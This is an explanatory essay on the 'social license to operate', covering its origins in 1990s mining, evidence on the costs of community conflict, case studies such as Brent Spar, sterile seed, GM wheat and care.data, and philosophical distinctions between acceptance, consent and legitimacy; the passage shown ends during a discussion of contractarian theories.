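# Social license and whether AI developers should forgo lawful deployments the public opposes

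## What a social license is and where the idea came from

A social license is the continuing acceptance of an organization's activity by the people it affects, as distinct from legal permission. A mining company can hold every permit the government requires and still fail to open its mine because people who live nearby block the road, go to court, or persuade the next government to reverse the decision. Another company with the same permits may dig for thirty years because it has a social license from the nearby town, whose residents grumble but put up with the mine.

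A legal license is permission from a public authority, or simply the absence of any law forbidding the activity. Mines usually need many permits, while most software needs none. An AI developer is therefore likely to have its legal license before anyone outside the company has heard of the product, and if the public objects, it usually objects to something lawful. Deployment means making an AI system available for use, whether the developer sells it, releases it or operates it itself. A developer forgoes a lawful deployment by never launching it, or by pausing, narrowing or withdrawing it. Whether developers should do this when the public objects is a fairly new question, but mining companies faced an older version of it in the 1990s. Much of the vocabulary, and some of the best evidence on what opposition costs, comes from their experience.

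Social license has no universally accepted definition. According to *The Social Licence to Operate* (Breakey, 2023), the most common one refers to the ongoing acceptance of an organization's operations by its stakeholders, especially local people and "those capable of disrupting operations or limiting their profitability". These two groups overlap but are not identical. A farmer downstream of a mine bears its effects but may be unable to disrupt it, while a bank on another continent bears almost none of its effects but can cripple the project by refusing a loan. The tension between the two groups has existed throughout the idea's history.

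### Who first used the phrase

The term "social license" is usually credited to Jim Cooney, a Canadian who had studied philosophy and political science before he joined the mining business. According to the Canadian Mining Hall of Fame, he became director of international and public affairs at the mining company Placer Dome in 1988, responsible for assessing and managing social and political risks in the countries where the company explored and mined. In March 1997 he spoke at a World Bank meeting in Washington. According to *The social license to operate* (Thomson, 2019), Cooney used the phrase to argue that a company needs both a legal license from the government and the support of local communities, who can grant or withhold an unwritten license of their own. Without that support, a project risks conflict, delay or worse. The phrase came up again two months later at a World Bank meeting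 on mines and communities in Quito, Ecuador, where people from industry, civil society and the communities took to it.

Cooney did much to spread the expression, but he did not invent it. In *Questioning the origin of the expression ‘social licence to operate’*, Vanclay (2026) searched newspaper archives, conference papers and academic databases and found several earlier uses. Florence Hamrick used the exact phrase in an education thesis about colleges, which earned her a doctorate in May 1996. John Colligan, a director at Shell, warned in a speech that June that an oil company could lose its social license. In August Don Argus, managing director of the National Australia Bank, said Australian banks had only a tenuous hold on theirs.

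Some scholars had already credited the term to Henson Moore instead of Cooney. Moore wrote about the social license in a paper-industry magazine in October 1996. Vanclay himself credited Moore as recently as August 2024, in *Social Licence to Operate*, a reading list for the International Association for Impact Assessment. But Moore had told Vanclay in 2018 that he had not coined the term and could not remember where he had picked it up. All these early writers used it in passing, as if their readers already knew it.

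Vanclay then traced the shorter phrase "licence to operate" further back. Between 1993 and 1995 the Royal Society of Arts in London ran Tomorrow's Company, an inquiry among British business leaders. Its final report used "licence to operate" fourteen times, without the word "social", to mean public confidence in the legitimacy of a company's operations and conduct, though it never defined the phrase. The inquiry criticized old-fashioned companies for believing that "the law adequately describes the public acceptability of business conduct". In 1993 Mark Goyder, who directed the inquiry, had compared the license to a trampoline held up at its four corners by customers, investors, employees and the community. If one of them pulls too hard, the gymnast cannot jump. In November 1996 a columnist in the *Investors Chronicle* misquoted the report, adding "social" before the phrase.

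Nobody knows who coined the full expression, as Vanclay acknowledges, but dated documents from before March 1997 rule out Cooney. Vanclay's suggestion that the inquiry spread the idea through the business world is a reasonable guess. But when he wrote to Goyder in October 2025, Goyder recalled hearing of the "licence to operate" in 1992 from Bob Malpas, a former managing director of BP, who told him the phrase was already common in the extractive industries. If Goyder's memory of a conversation more than thirty years earlier is right, the familiar story has the wrong inventor and year but may well have the right industry.

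### What mining companies needed it for

Mining had a bad reputation in the 1990s. Chemical spills and failures of tailings dams, which hold back mine waste, had made headlines, and mining ranked last of 24 industries in a 1996 Roper poll of Americans, behind tobacco. Companies could tolerate being unpopular with city dwellers who never saw a mine, but trouble with the people living near one was a more serious problem. Ok Tedi is an example of how such trouble arose.

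BHP, the Australian mining company, ran the Ok Tedi copper and gold mine in the mountains of Papua New Guinea with the government's permission. The mine sent sediment down a long river system, harming people who lived far downstream, and landholders there took BHP to court. After a long controversy, the company settled with them in June 1996. That December, its deputy chairman, Jerry Ellis, said in a newspaper interview, which Vanclay quotes at length, that any company had to gain a "social licence" to operate successfully. He equated this with broad community consent. Ellis said BHP had made a mistake at Ok Tedi. It had known about the group that suffered the worst sedimentation and had talked to them, "but we hadn't listened to them carefully enough".

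Ellis attributed the failure to BHP's poor execution of a sound policy. A reader might doubt that, since the sediment did the damage and better listening alone would not have removed it. Still, the interview shows executives beginning to see that the people who could cause the company the most trouble were not necessarily those living nearby or those the government had in mind when approving the mine. The trouble also reached Canada, where BHP had applied for a diamond mining license in the Northwest Territories. People from the Ok Tedi region spoke against the company during the two-year public review, but BHP got the license.

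According to Breakey, Cooney concluded from such episodes that local communities, sometimes with help from international campaign groups, had gained the power to disrupt a mine or impose serious costs on it. Obeying the law and having the national government's support no longer protected an investment, so companies also needed local acceptance. Cooney called this acceptance a "social license," a term mining executives would grasp at once because they spent much of their time applying for licenses.

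### How it works without an issuing office

A review by Australia's national science agency, CSIRO (2018), describes a social license as tacit, intangible and specific to its context. It adds that a company has to earn the license, which shifts as people's experience of an operation changes. Unlike a legal license, it has no issuing office, written terms or expiry date. In the late 1990s, managers at the Canadian forestry company MacMillan Bloedel looked for a definition, found none, and defined the term themselves as meeting social expectations beyond the law.

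A community can withdraw a social license at any time. A town that welcomed a mine in its first year can turn against it in its tenth, after the wells go dry or the promised jobs go to outsiders. The Ethics Centre's *Social license to operate* (2018) calls the license "hard to win, easy to lose". Vanclay insists that communities grant the license and that companies cannot simply assert that they have it. He adds that open protest shows the license is missing, but a lack of protest does not show that a company has it. People may keep quiet because they approve, or because they are afraid, badly informed or resigned.

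Acceptance also comes in degrees. In 2011 Ian Thomson and Robert Boutilier, two consultants who had worked with mining companies, arranged these degrees in a pyramid of four levels, with a condition for moving from each level to the next.

| Level | What a project must have to rise above it |
|---|---|
| Withheld or withdrawn: people reject the project | Legitimacy: the company engages with people according to the local "rules of the game" |
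| Acceptance: people tolerate the project | Credibility: the two sides formally negotiate who will do what, and agree on it |
| Approval: people support the project | Trust: people come to feel that they share in the project |
| Identification: people regard the project as partly their own | Nothing further; this is the top |

A company that starts drilling before it has spoken to anyone the village regards as a leader fails at legitimacy, and generous payments later may not repair that. A company that consults the right people but makes vague promises can win tolerance but get no further, because nobody can hold it to anything. Identification is rare enough that a company would be unwise to plan on it. The lowest boundary matters most in deciding when to give up a lawful project, because a project at the level of acceptance may have many neighbors who dislike it but still let it continue.

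The pyramid sorts projects by level but doesn't explain what moves people from one level to another. Kieren Moffat and Airong Zhang, then at CSIRO, proposed a survey model to explain this in 2014. Kleene (2020) summarizes the model in *On granting a social license to operate*. It has three factors that influence acceptance: the amount and quality of residents' contact with the company, whether they think the company treats them fairly when it makes decisions (procedural fairness), and the impacts they experience. The model's main claim is that all three affect acceptance by changing how much residents trust the company. Good contact with company staff, for example, leads residents to trust the company more, and that trust leads them to accept the mine. The model therefore predicts that holding more town meetings won't increase acceptance unless the meetings also increase trust.

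Fairness in the model concerns how the company makes decisions, not how much each resident gets. Later work added the distribution of benefits and moved from mining regions to whole countries. In *Understanding the social licence to operate of mining at the national scale*, Zhang, Moffat and colleagues compared Australia, China and Chile. They examined how trust in the industry depends on whether people think the benefits of mining are fairly shared, whether they think the industry deals fairly with society, and whether they have confidence in the rules and institutions that govern it. A company doesn't control those rules and institutions, so it can behave well and still be distrusted because people lack confidence in its regulator.

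Vanclay argues that the social license is a metaphor, "certainly not something that should be measured", and that a single survey misses a relationship that keeps changing. His objection is fair to companies that just want a score for their annual report. But a company that refuses to measure anything will learn that it has lost residents' support only when they block a road. Repeated surveys about fairness and trust can detect the decline well before then.

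### What it costs to lose one

The loss of a social license shows up as blockades, boycotts, lawsuits, new laws or canceled permits. To find out what such events cost, Franks, Davis and colleagues (2014), in *Conflict translates environmental and social risk into business costs*, gathered public information on 50 long or escalated conflicts between mining companies and communities. They also held 45 confidential interviews, mostly with people from mining, oil and gas companies, but also with some from banks, law firms and industry bodies.

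Protesters had blockaded the project in 25 of the 50 cases. Someone had died in 21, private property was damaged in 17, and the conflict ended with the project suspended or abandoned in 15. These counts don't measure how often an ordinary mine runs into such trouble, because the researchers picked conflicts that were already serious and that they could document or knew at first hand. The conflicts usually began with complaints, petitions and legal procedures and only later turned into physical protest, so companies had commonly had a chance to talk first. Pollution and access to water or land were the most frequent triggers, but older grievances about who got the benefits and whether anyone was consulted lay beneath them.

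Delay was the most frequent cost. Several interviewees estimated that a large mine, costing between US$3 billion and US$5 billion to build, loses about US$20 million in net present value for each week that conflict holds up production. Net present value counts money as worth less the later it arrives. The researchers checked the estimate against the published accounts of a Latin American mine, where a nine-month delay during construction in 2010 had added US$750 million to the cost, also roughly US$20 million a week. At that rate, a year's delay costs between a fifth and a third of the construction budget.

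The estimate deserves some caution because it rests on confidential interviews and one outside check. Some of the interviewees worked in community relations, where a large number helps to persuade the finance department. Three of the researchers had also done paid work for mining companies, though for governments and civil society groups too. The estimate is believable as an order of magnitude, and there are public accounts of the biggest losses. In 2006 the developers of the Esquel project in Argentina wrote down US$379 million in assets. In Peru, Anglo American redesigned its Quellaveco mine after protests over water, and the estimated cost rose from US$3.3 billion to US$5 billion.

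The clearest case of a project losing its legal license after failing to win a social one comes from the Indian state of Orissa, now Odisha. A subsidiary of Vedanta Resources planned a bauxite mine there to feed a refinery worth US$1 billion. After long protests over Indigenous rights, land and the environment, the Indian government revoked the project's environmental permits in 2010, and Vedanta's shares fell by about 10 percent. In 2013 the Supreme Court gave the area's village councils a legal veto over the mine, and all twelve rejected it.

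*Costs of Company-Community Conflict in the Extractive Sector* (Davis and Franks 2014) attributes companies' frequent failure to avoid these large costs partly to bookkeeping. Most firms never add up what conflict costs them. Individual sites absorb the losses into their operating budgets, while spending on preventing conflict appears as a plain expense that someone can cut. Managers' time is rarely counted. One company assumed that the manager in charge of an asset would spend 5 percent of the working week on this kind of risk, but in one country in the Asia-Pacific region the real share was between 35 and 50 percent. When another company added up the costs for about a dozen projects, the total was more than US$6 billion over two years, and the board began to pay attention.

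In the 50 cases, the conflicts that stopped a project came disproportionately while the company was still studying feasibility or building. A company under pressure may withdraw or redesign the project before it has invested the money. Once the mine is making money, Franks and colleagues found, the company is more likely to make small changes to its plans or pay for a clinic, and both the company and the government have more reason to defend the mine.

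### From a business risk to a moral demand

The cost evidence shows that ignoring neighbors' refusal can be expensive, but not that a company ought to respect it. A company can simply budget for the expense. Franks and colleagues found at least one that had done so, including a 50 percent margin in its construction costs to cover delays from community conflict. They worried that firms would become skilled at pricing in opposition without addressing its causes. Breakey points out that, on this narrow reading, a company doesn't need to hold a social license at all, as long as it avoids losing one in a way that hurts it.

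Breakey reads Cooney's first use of the term as practical in this sense, describing a new fact of business life to the people who had to manage it. Twenty years later, in *Reflections on the 20th anniversary of the term 'social licence'*, Cooney (2017) observed that opponents of mining now asserted the need for a social license as "an inviolable principle". He added that many people might suppose the term had come from civil society, when he had introduced it as a way for companies to think about political and social risk.

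The two meanings can give opposite answers about the same project. If a social license is a matter of risk, a poor, scattered community that can't block a road or hire a lawyer has no license to withhold, and the company may proceed. If it is a moral requirement, that community's refusal counts as much as anyone's, and perhaps more, since its members have no other protection. Conversely, a small, well-connected group can make a project ruinously expensive without having any special claim to decide its fate. Philosophers dispute whether acceptance has moral force of its own. But opponents who say that a lawful project lacks a social license are now usually making the moral claim, and an executive who takes this only as a warning of trouble has misunderstood them.

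## Lawful projects given up in energy, biotechnology and health data

Mining executives learned about social license from people who lived beside their mines. From the mid-1990s, organizations in other fields also began giving up projects because of opposition, often from people who lived nowhere near them. Four of these projects were an oil installation, a seed technology, a strain of wheat and a medical database. The cases are well known partly because the organization gave way, so they are poor evidence of how often organizations ignore objections and carry on. They are more useful for judging whether giving way did any good.

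### Brent Spar, 1995

The Brent Spar was a floating steel tank, about 147 meters tall, in which Shell stored crude oil from the Brent field in the North Sea until tankers collected it. A pipeline made it redundant, and Shell stopped using it in 1991. According to The Pop History Dig's *The Brent Spar Fight* (2019), Shell spent 30 months comparing 13 ways to get rid of it. The cheapest was to sink it in the Atlantic northwest of Scotland, in more than 2,000 meters of water. Shell's consultants expected sinking it to do little environmental harm, and the company chose to do so.

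The British government approved the disposal and notified other European governments, as an international convention on the North-East Atlantic required. Lofstedt, then a lecturer in environmental strategy at the University of Surrey, notes that none responded within the 60 days allowed. Britain then issued the disposal license.

Greenpeace activists boarded the Spar with cameras on April 30, 1995, and stayed for about three weeks. The historian Hacke (2023) describes two motives. Greenpeace feared that the sinking would set a precedent for other North Sea installations nearing the end of their lives. It also held that dumping waste at sea was simply wrong, and that if ordinary people had to sort and recycle their rubbish, so should Shell.

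When Shell began towing the Spar toward the Atlantic in June, drivers in Germany boycotted its filling stations. Lofstedt puts the fall in sales at 10 to 20 percent across 1,700 German stations. *Brent Spar*, Greenpeace's own history, puts it at about 50 percent, which looks too high. A few people fire-bombed two stations and shot at another, and Greenpeace reminded its supporters that it did not condone violence. The German, Danish and Swedish governments now deplored a plan they had not opposed a few months earlier.

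Shell canceled the sinking of the Brent Spar on June 20, hours before it was due. The company still maintained that deep-water disposal was the best option for the environment, but said its European subsidiaries were in an untenable position. Shell apologized to John Major, the British prime minister, who had defended the plan in Parliament and called Shell's board "wimps". According to The Independent's *Shell 'wimps' apologise to Major*, the energy minister still wanted the company to give up its tax relief on the extra cost of dismantling the Spar on land, about £35 million.

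Four days before the cancellation, Greenpeace had announced that about 5,500 tonnes of oil remained on board. Shell's estimate was 53 tonnes of oil and oily wax. In September Peter Melchett, the head of Greenpeace UK, wrote to Shell to apologize. The activists had sampled the tanks by lowering containers down vent pipes, and had probably collected oil trapped in the pipes (Schoon, 1995, *Greenpeace's Brent Spar apology*). Det Norske Veritas, a Norwegian certification body that Shell hired to take an inventory, estimated 74 to 103 tonnes. It also found a mistake in Shell's figure for PCBs, a class of persistent toxic chemicals. Shell had reported fewer than 20 grams, but the inspectors thought there could be up to eight kilograms (The Independent, *'Glaring error' on Brent Spar toxic waste*).

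Shell moored the Spar in a Norwegian fjord while it looked for another plan. In 1998 it chose to have contractors cut the hull into rings, clean them and set them on the seabed as the base of a new quay near Stavanger. Marine Link's *Controversial Brent Spar Disposal Costs Soar* (1999) reports that dismantling cost $25 million, nearly twice the estimate, on top of $11.8 million already spent on the abandoned sinking. Shell had expected the reuse to save energy overall, but it had a net loss of 115,000 gigajoules, more than double the loss Det Norske Veritas had projected for deep-sea disposal. But nobody was injured, and Shell reported no pollution of the sea. The workers found 150 tons of oil.

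Greenpeace's case that sinking the Spar alone would do serious damage was weak. An independent scientific group set up at the government's request concluded that the global impact of sinking large structures like it would be very small. But Shell's case was careless. Rice, who sat on that group, wrote in *The beached buoy* (1996) that the studies by Shell's consultants contained "a number of glaring errors". Two scientists from the laboratory that knew the area best complained that nobody had consulted them. They said that a report for Shell had wrongly described the deep sea as poor in species and had ignored undersea storms that might carry pollution upward.

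The false oil figure probably did not cause the outcome, because the boycott was already under way when Greenpeace published it. For most of the campaign, the group had relied on Shell's own figures for the toxic contents. Rice's more serious complaint was that Greenpeace objected to all dumping at sea on principle, yet won the public over with frightening talk of radioactivity and heavy metals. If so, many boycotters were acting on a mostly wrong claim about harm, in support of a principle that evidence about the Spar's contents could not settle.

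The principle held up better than the claim about harm. Within weeks, most of the convention's member governments backed a moratorium on dumping offshore installations, and in 1998 they adopted a ban with exceptions for some of the largest steel and concrete structures. Shell later tried to use those exceptions for the Brent field's platforms, leaving concrete legs in place with oily waste inside them. Greenpeace boarded rigs there again in 2019. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2024)153* (2024) records that the Commission and other members objected to the plan, and proposes supporting a change to the ban so that the exceptions could not cover such waste.

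### Sterile seed, 1999

Sterile-seed technology alters a crop so that the grain a farmer harvests will not sprout if planted, which means the farmer has to buy new seed every season. Critics named it "Terminator". The US Department of Agriculture and Delta & Pine Land, a cottonseed company, had jointly patented one version, and in spring 1998 the agricultural company Monsanto announced that it would merge with Delta & Pine Land. The law was no obstacle to developing the technology, since a government department had helped to invent it. Monsanto estimated that the technology was at least five years from sale.

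Farmers, environmental groups and development agencies protested for well over a year, worried above all about poor farmers in Africa, Asia and Latin America, most of whom replant seed from their own harvests. Their most effective ally was Gordon Conway, an agricultural scientist who had worked for years with peasant farmers and ran the Rockefeller Foundation in New York. Monsanto could hardly dismiss him as an enemy of biotechnology, because his foundation had paid to train some 400 scientists in it and supported Golden Rice, a vitamin-enriched crop. In June 1999 he addressed Monsanto's board. *Genetically Modified Crops* records that he advised the company to disavow the sterile-seed systems, label engineered food and stop relying on patents in developing countries.

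Monsanto had already promised in April not to sell any such technology until an independent review was complete. On October 4, Shapiro (1999), in *Open Letter From Monsanto CEO Robert B. Shapiro*, told Conway that the company was publicly committing never to commercialize seed made sterile in this way. Monsanto gave up little at the time. Shapiro acknowledged that it did not yet own any sterile-seed technology and that the technology's usefulness to the business was speculative. Graham (2001), in *Learning from the "Terminator" debacle*, gives most weight to Conway's rebuke but lists other motives, including damage to the company's image and share price and the risk of scaring off foreign partners.

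Shapiro also did not rule out using Monsanto's patented methods for switching off only the engineered trait, which would leave the seed able to grow. Campaigners noticed this at once. The Western Producer's *Halt on terminator gene gets critics reevaluating* reported that the president of Canada's National Farmers Union called the pledge "welcome news in a very small sort of way".

The merger with Delta & Pine Land fell through in 1999. ETC Group, one of the campaigning organizations, linked the collapse to the controversy, while another account attributes it to a slow antitrust review. In 2005 Monsanto published a new version of its pledge that covered sterile seed only "in food crops", which would have left it free to use the technology in cotton. After a campaigner complained, Monsanto apologized for the confusion and restated the commitment without the exception, adding the word "Period."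 Two years later, Monsanto acquired the technology it had promised not to sell when the US Justice Department let it buy Delta & Pine Land on condition that it sold other seed businesses.

The objectors were right about what the technology was for. Shapiro himself described it as a way for companies to protect their investment, and sterile seed does this by preventing farmers from replanting what they harvest. It is harder to judge whether it would have made poor farmers worse off, because no farmers ever used it. Farmers who kept to their own varieties could in principle have gone on saving seed, but sterile varieties might have crowded out the others, or people might have unknowingly planted grain that could not grow. Sterile plants might also have kept engineered genes from spreading. The company had no product and an uncertain market, so it gave up very little by deferring to a reasonable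 fear.

### Genetically modified wheat, 2004

Monsanto had also engineered Roundup Ready wheat to survive the company's own weedkiller, so that farmers could spray a field without killing the crop. It had field-tested the wheat since 1997 and applied for approval in Canada and the United States. Neither country had finished its review when Monsanto stopped the project, so the company could not yet legally sell the wheat. The case is still relevant because approval would not have dealt with the main objection, which was the wheat's effect on markets. The Western Producer's *Monsanto floats U.S.-only GM wheat release* explained that Canadian regulators did not consider market effects when deciding whether to allow a new crop.

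Many growers expected to lose their customers in Europe and Japan if Monsanto's engineered wheat entered the supply. The Canadian Wheat Board, a farmer-controlled body that sold western Canadian wheat to more than 70 countries, warned that buyers would reject Canadian wheat if the government approved Monsanto's. Even the US National Association of Wheat Growers, which supported engineered wheat, concluded that nobody could sell it yet.

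On May 10, 2004, Monsanto (2004) announced that it was deferring the wheat until other engineered wheat traits reached the market. It said it had reviewed its research spending and consulted the industry. It ended its breeding and field research on the wheat. A spokesperson denied there was a consumer revolt. Monsanto again gave up little, since wheat had taken less than one percent of its research budget. The Canadian Wheat Board (2004) welcomed the news, saying the wheat offered few agronomic benefits and threatened premium markets.

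The Board then also asked Monsanto to let its Canadian application lapse, because approval alone would create uncertainty among customers, even if the wheat was not on sale.

Monsanto had also considered selling the wheat only in the United States. The president of U.S. Wheat Associates, which promoted American wheat abroad, warned that Canada would gain if it stayed free of the engineered crop, since importers could buy from there instead. The usual argument against holding back is substitution, where another supplier provides the product and takes the business, but here the supplier that held back would have had the advantage.

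The growers objected because they expected buyers to refuse the wheat even if it was safe, and buyers were already telling them so. The Board had sales to protect and therefore good reason to stress this risk, but growers who favored the technology reached the same conclusion about the market. The weakness of such a decision is that it treats importers' preferences as settled, whether or not they rest on good evidence. Farmers who wanted easier weed control had to give it up because of what foreign customers believed.

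### care.data, 2013 to 2016

NHS England's care.data program was a plan to collect patients' records every month from family doctors, known as general practitioners (GPs), and hold them centrally for planning, research and other uses. Parliament had provided for this in the Health and Social Care Act 2012, which created a body with the power to obtain identifiable records. GP practices had to hand them over unless a patient opted out. Officials could also point to better medical research, an aim few people would oppose.

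Patients, doctors and privacy campaigners objected within weeks of the public information campaign. They worried that insurers and other companies might get the data, that supposedly anonymous records could reveal who someone was, and that people would stop confiding in their doctors. They also complained about how NHS England had informed them of the program. It sent a leaflet to 26.5 million households but did not address it to individual patients, and named the program only to point readers to a website. The leaflet explained the benefits of sharing data but not the risks, and included no opt-out form.

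In February 2014 NHS England suspended the program for six months. The pause lasted far longer, and the organization closed care.data in 2016.

Carter, Laurie and Dixon-Woods (2015) gave the best-known explanation in *The social licence for research*, written during the suspension. They found three failures behind the strong resistance to care.data, a lawful program with a plausible public benefit. They didn't try to judge whether the program was right or wrong.

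One concerned trust. They argued that patients who join a medical study rarely understand its consent form fully. Instead, patients rely on signs, including the form itself, that the people running the study are respectable and will protect them. An unaddressed leaflet that looked like junk mail gave the opposite signal. So more information alone would not have saved care.data, although the lack of it showed how little NHS England understood about what patients needed.

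Another failure concerned the doctor's role. Carter and colleagues drew on the sociologist Everett Hughes, who used "licence" to mean society's permission for an occupation to carry out particular activities. Patients tell a GP intimate things because GPs have a duty of confidence. The law allowed the state to collect this information, but many patients had not thought that their records could leave the practice.

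The third was doubt about whether the program served the public good. NHS England listed six aims for care.data and explicitly tied research to economic growth. People who give their data freely expect it to help other patients and may resent helping a company make money.

Officials had some reason to expect support. In 2006 the Academy of Medical Sciences had argued that the public would accept wider research on medical records than cautious regulators allowed. But as Carter and colleagues pointed out, most of the evidence on patients' attitudes came from people who had agreed to take part in a specific study, often about their own illness. NHS England was asking for something different, from everyone, and it counted people who did not reply as having agreed.

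Carter and colleagues made this diagnosis after the event and did not survey the objectors to check it. Their comparison with Scotland supports the diagnosis but does not test it either. Researchers and officials there worked within existing law, consulted the public, and chose between consent, anonymization and official authorization according to the risks of each project. If that approach works, the objectors in England had reason to oppose the way NHS England went about collecting the data without opposing research on medical records.

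Their complaints about the process were well founded, since an opt-out protects only people who know about it. Their fears about harm are harder to assess. The body that was to hold the data acknowledged a small risk that someone could identify patients with rare diseases, but the leaflet did not mention it. But closing the program delayed research that might have helped other patients, and no one has a good way to estimate how many.

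### The Canadian pipeline dispute

Few people in these four cases argued over the phrase "social license", except in Canada, where it became part of the dispute. Jim Cooney had popularized it for mines in developing countries, but two decades later politicians and environmentalists regularly used it about oil pipelines at home, according to CFJC Today's *How social licence came to dominate the pipeline debate in Canada*. Opponents said that a pipeline with a government permit still lacked a social license. Supporters used the term too, and Alberta's government presented its 2015 climate plan partly as a way to earn social license for new pipelines.

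Critics said that this undermined the permit process. In 2014 Brian Lee Crowley, who ran the Macdonald-Laurier Institute, an Ottawa think tank, argued that demands for a social license could become an attack on democracy. On this view, people who lost their case before a regulator created by elected governments could still claim that a project lacked a social license, even though no identifiable body grants one and a refusal can't be appealed. Newspaper columnists later called social license a myth and a scam.

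The critics had a point about the slogan. If neither side has to say who grants the license or how anyone would know it had been granted, each can claim the result it wants. But Cooney's practical warning still holds, since opponents can tie up a permitted pipeline in court. Lawsuits are part of the legal process, so some of what critics called an extra veto was within the law.

### Who could stop the projects, and what the objectors gained

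The people who could stop these projects were often not the ones the projects would have affected. German drivers faced no risk from a steel tank on the floor of the Atlantic, but they could buy their petrol elsewhere. Exxon owned part of the Spar but largely escaped the boycott. Sterile seed mattered a great deal to poor farmers, but they had no power over Monsanto, and their case reached its board through the president of a rich foundation. The people affected were closer to those with power in the case of wheat, where growers stood to lose sales and their customers could refuse the grain. They were closest in the case of care.data, where patients could withdraw their own records once they had heard of the program.

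Deferring to the objectors usually gave them what they asked for, but not always what they cared about. Greenpeace got the precedent it wanted, though the disposal used more energy than the sinking would have. The seed campaigners won their main demand but not an end to other genetic controls on seed. The wheat growers protected their markets. Patients who feared for their privacy saw care.data closed, but some of them presumably also wanted the research, and they got no safer version of the program.

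Shell never returned to its plan to sink the Brent Spar, and Monsanto reaffirmed its promise not to commercialize sterile seed after campaigners noticed that it had weakened the wording. Monsanto deferred its engineered wheat rather than abandoning it, and said it would keep watching for a time when the market might accept it. Other organizations mostly could not carry out these projects instead. Only Shell and its partner owned the Brent Spar, only the state could collect every patient's records, and no rival could sell engineered wheat to importers who did not want it. Sterile seed was more likely to be developed by others, because other companies had sought patents on similar methods and Monsanto's promise did not bind them.

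The strongest protection came when governments turned an objection into law. In 1995 a Shell executive said the company would not propose sea dumping for old installations again. When Shell later wanted to leave the concrete legs of its Brent platforms in the sea, the 1998 ban required Britain to consult the other governments, which gave them a formal occasion to object.

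## Acceptance, acceptability, consent and legitimacy

The phrase "social license" conflates four ideas: that people accept an activity, that it is morally acceptable, that those it affects have consented to it, and that whoever approved it did so rightfully. A project can meet any one of these conditions and fail the rest. The German drivers who boycotted Shell in 1995 refused to accept its plan to sink the Brent Spar, although an independent scientific group later concluded that sinking it would have done very little harm. English patients objected to care.data largely because nobody had properly asked them. In Canada, people argued about whether a regulator's approval gave a company the right to build a pipeline. Opponents in each dispute could have said that the project lacked a social license, but they would have meant different things.

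### Four ideas in one phrase

Social acceptance means that people tolerate or approve of an activity. Suppose a poor town welcomes a smelter that will poison its children with lead. The company has hidden its emissions figures, and the mayor approved the plant in return for a bribe. The townspeople accept the smelter, but it is morally indefensible. They have not consented to the poisoning, because they do not know about it. The mayor also had no right to sell the permit.

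*Social license to operate: an institutional critique and research framework* (Glückler and Gutiérrez, 2025) describes how villagers on Bangka Island in Indonesia at first accepted offshore tin dredging because they knew little about its likely effects. Public meetings gave them no active part in the decision. Most supporters cited compensation and royalties as their main reasons, and a quarter said they had simply followed the majority.

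Ethical acceptability is whether an activity is morally justified, whatever people think of it. Suppose a city wants to put a harmless air-quality sensor on a lamppost, and a false rumor that it causes cancer makes residents furious. The council approves the sensor at a closed meeting, although its own rules required a public one. Nobody on the street accepts the sensor or has consented to it, and the council acted improperly, but there is nothing wrong with having the sensor there. *Telemedicine in nursing homes* notes that people may accept something that ethics forbids or reject something that it allows. Acceptability is the hardest of the four ideas to isolate, because a lack of consent or a rigged decision can itself make an activity wrong. If the sensor also recorded conversations, the residents' refusal would matter much more.

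Consent is a person's or community's own authorization, which they can refuse and which changes what others may do to them. A surgeon who operates without it wrongs the patient, even if the operation succeeds. Consent is an act and acceptance is an attitude, so either can exist without the other. A farmer may sign a drilling lease because she needs the money and still resent the rig. If the well will also pollute the aquifer her neighbors drink from, and the regulator skipped its inspection, her consent lets the company onto her land but fixes neither of those problems.

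A decision or actor has normative legitimacy if it is rightful and sociological legitimacy if people believe it is. *Conceptual framework for increasing legitimacy and trust of sustainability governance* points out that people may obey a law they consider legitimate without agreeing with its content. A parliament might hold open hearings and a fair vote, then build a dam that floods a farming valley and turns out to be nearly useless. The farmers objected throughout and never consented, and the dam was a mistake, but the parliament had the right to build it. If only good decisions were legitimate, there would be little point in having a procedure for settling disagreements about which ones are good.

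Much of the trouble with "social license" comes from confusing these ideas. According to *Practitioner Summary IV*, the moral use of the term makes the ethical question of whether operations are acceptable depend on the descriptive question of whether key communities accept them. Taken literally, this would make the smelter acceptable simply because communities accept it, and the sensor unacceptable simply because they don't.

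### Dare's argument

In *The Normativity of Social Licence* (2023), the philosopher Tim Dare distinguishes the two accounts of social license in the literature. On the empirical account, an organization has or lacks a social license as a matter of fact. On the normative account, having or lacking one bears on what the organization ought to do. Dare argues that getting from the first account to the second is harder than advocates and critics of the concept assume.

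People often explain a social license by comparing it with the licenses that institutions issue, but the comparison doesn't give a social license the same moral force. Driving without a license is wrong, even for someone who drives well, because a legislature has given an agency the power to test drivers, the agency applies published standards to everyone, and the roads are safer as a result. A community's acceptance involves no such agency or standards, so the comparison supports only the practical point that the company can work undisturbed. That point doesn't show that the company ought to have the community's permission, since a shopkeeper who pays off a local gang can also work undisturbed, and nobody thinks shopkeepers ought to have the gang's permission.

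The other route builds morality into the definition of a social license. Some accounts include legitimacy, and others, as Breakey notes, add substantive requirements such as sustainable development. Suppose a social license means acceptance by a community that the company has informed and treated fairly. A project that has one is then, by definition, reasonably sound morally. But a survey alone can't show whether a project has a social license, because someone must first judge whether the company treated the community fairly. The danger is that a company will use an opinion poll, which measures acceptance, to establish its license and then claim the moral standing that the richer definition implies.

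Dare concludes that there is reason to be skeptical of moral conclusions drawn from the presence or absence of acceptance. The approval of affected communities may be one factor in deciding whether a practice ought to be approved, accepted or licensed, but it cannot settle the question.

Dare's argument is sound against the shortcut it targets, but it leaves open how much weight the one factor should carry, and most real disputes are about that. Someone who opposes a mine can drop the license metaphor and appeal directly to a principle, such as that it is wrong to impose serious burdens on people while ignoring their objections. Dare's conclusion allows this, but the opponent must then state the principle, defend it and weigh it against the reasons for the mine.

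Melé and Armengou (2016), in *Moral Legitimacy in Controversial Projects and Its Relationship with Social License*, also distinguish social license, the approval of those affected by an activity, from moral legitimacy, but they start from legitimacy. They argue that moral legitimacy has value in itself and helps executives convince stakeholders and the general public that a project is ethically acceptable. On this view, a company works out whether its project is justified before it tries to win approval.

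### Contracts and reflective equilibrium

A more ambitious answer to Dare comes from contractarianism, the family of theories that base legitimacy on agreement. Some business ethicists treat a social license as the agreement that makes a company's project legitimate. Borg and Unruh connect their social license framework for firms with the social contract, and Breakey suspects that this line of thought may explain the widespread assumption that industries should have social acceptance.

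Much depends on which kind of agreement counts. In the tradition of Thomas Hobbes, people agree to a bargain because it serves their interests, given what the others could do to them without one. A mining company reasons this way when it settles with the villages that can block its road and ignores those that cannot. Immanuel Kant instead used the social contract to test laws. For him, a law is unjust if a whole people could not possibly have agreed to it, and whether anyone actually agreed does not matter. Applied to companies, this test requires them to justify a project with reasons that the people it affects could accept.

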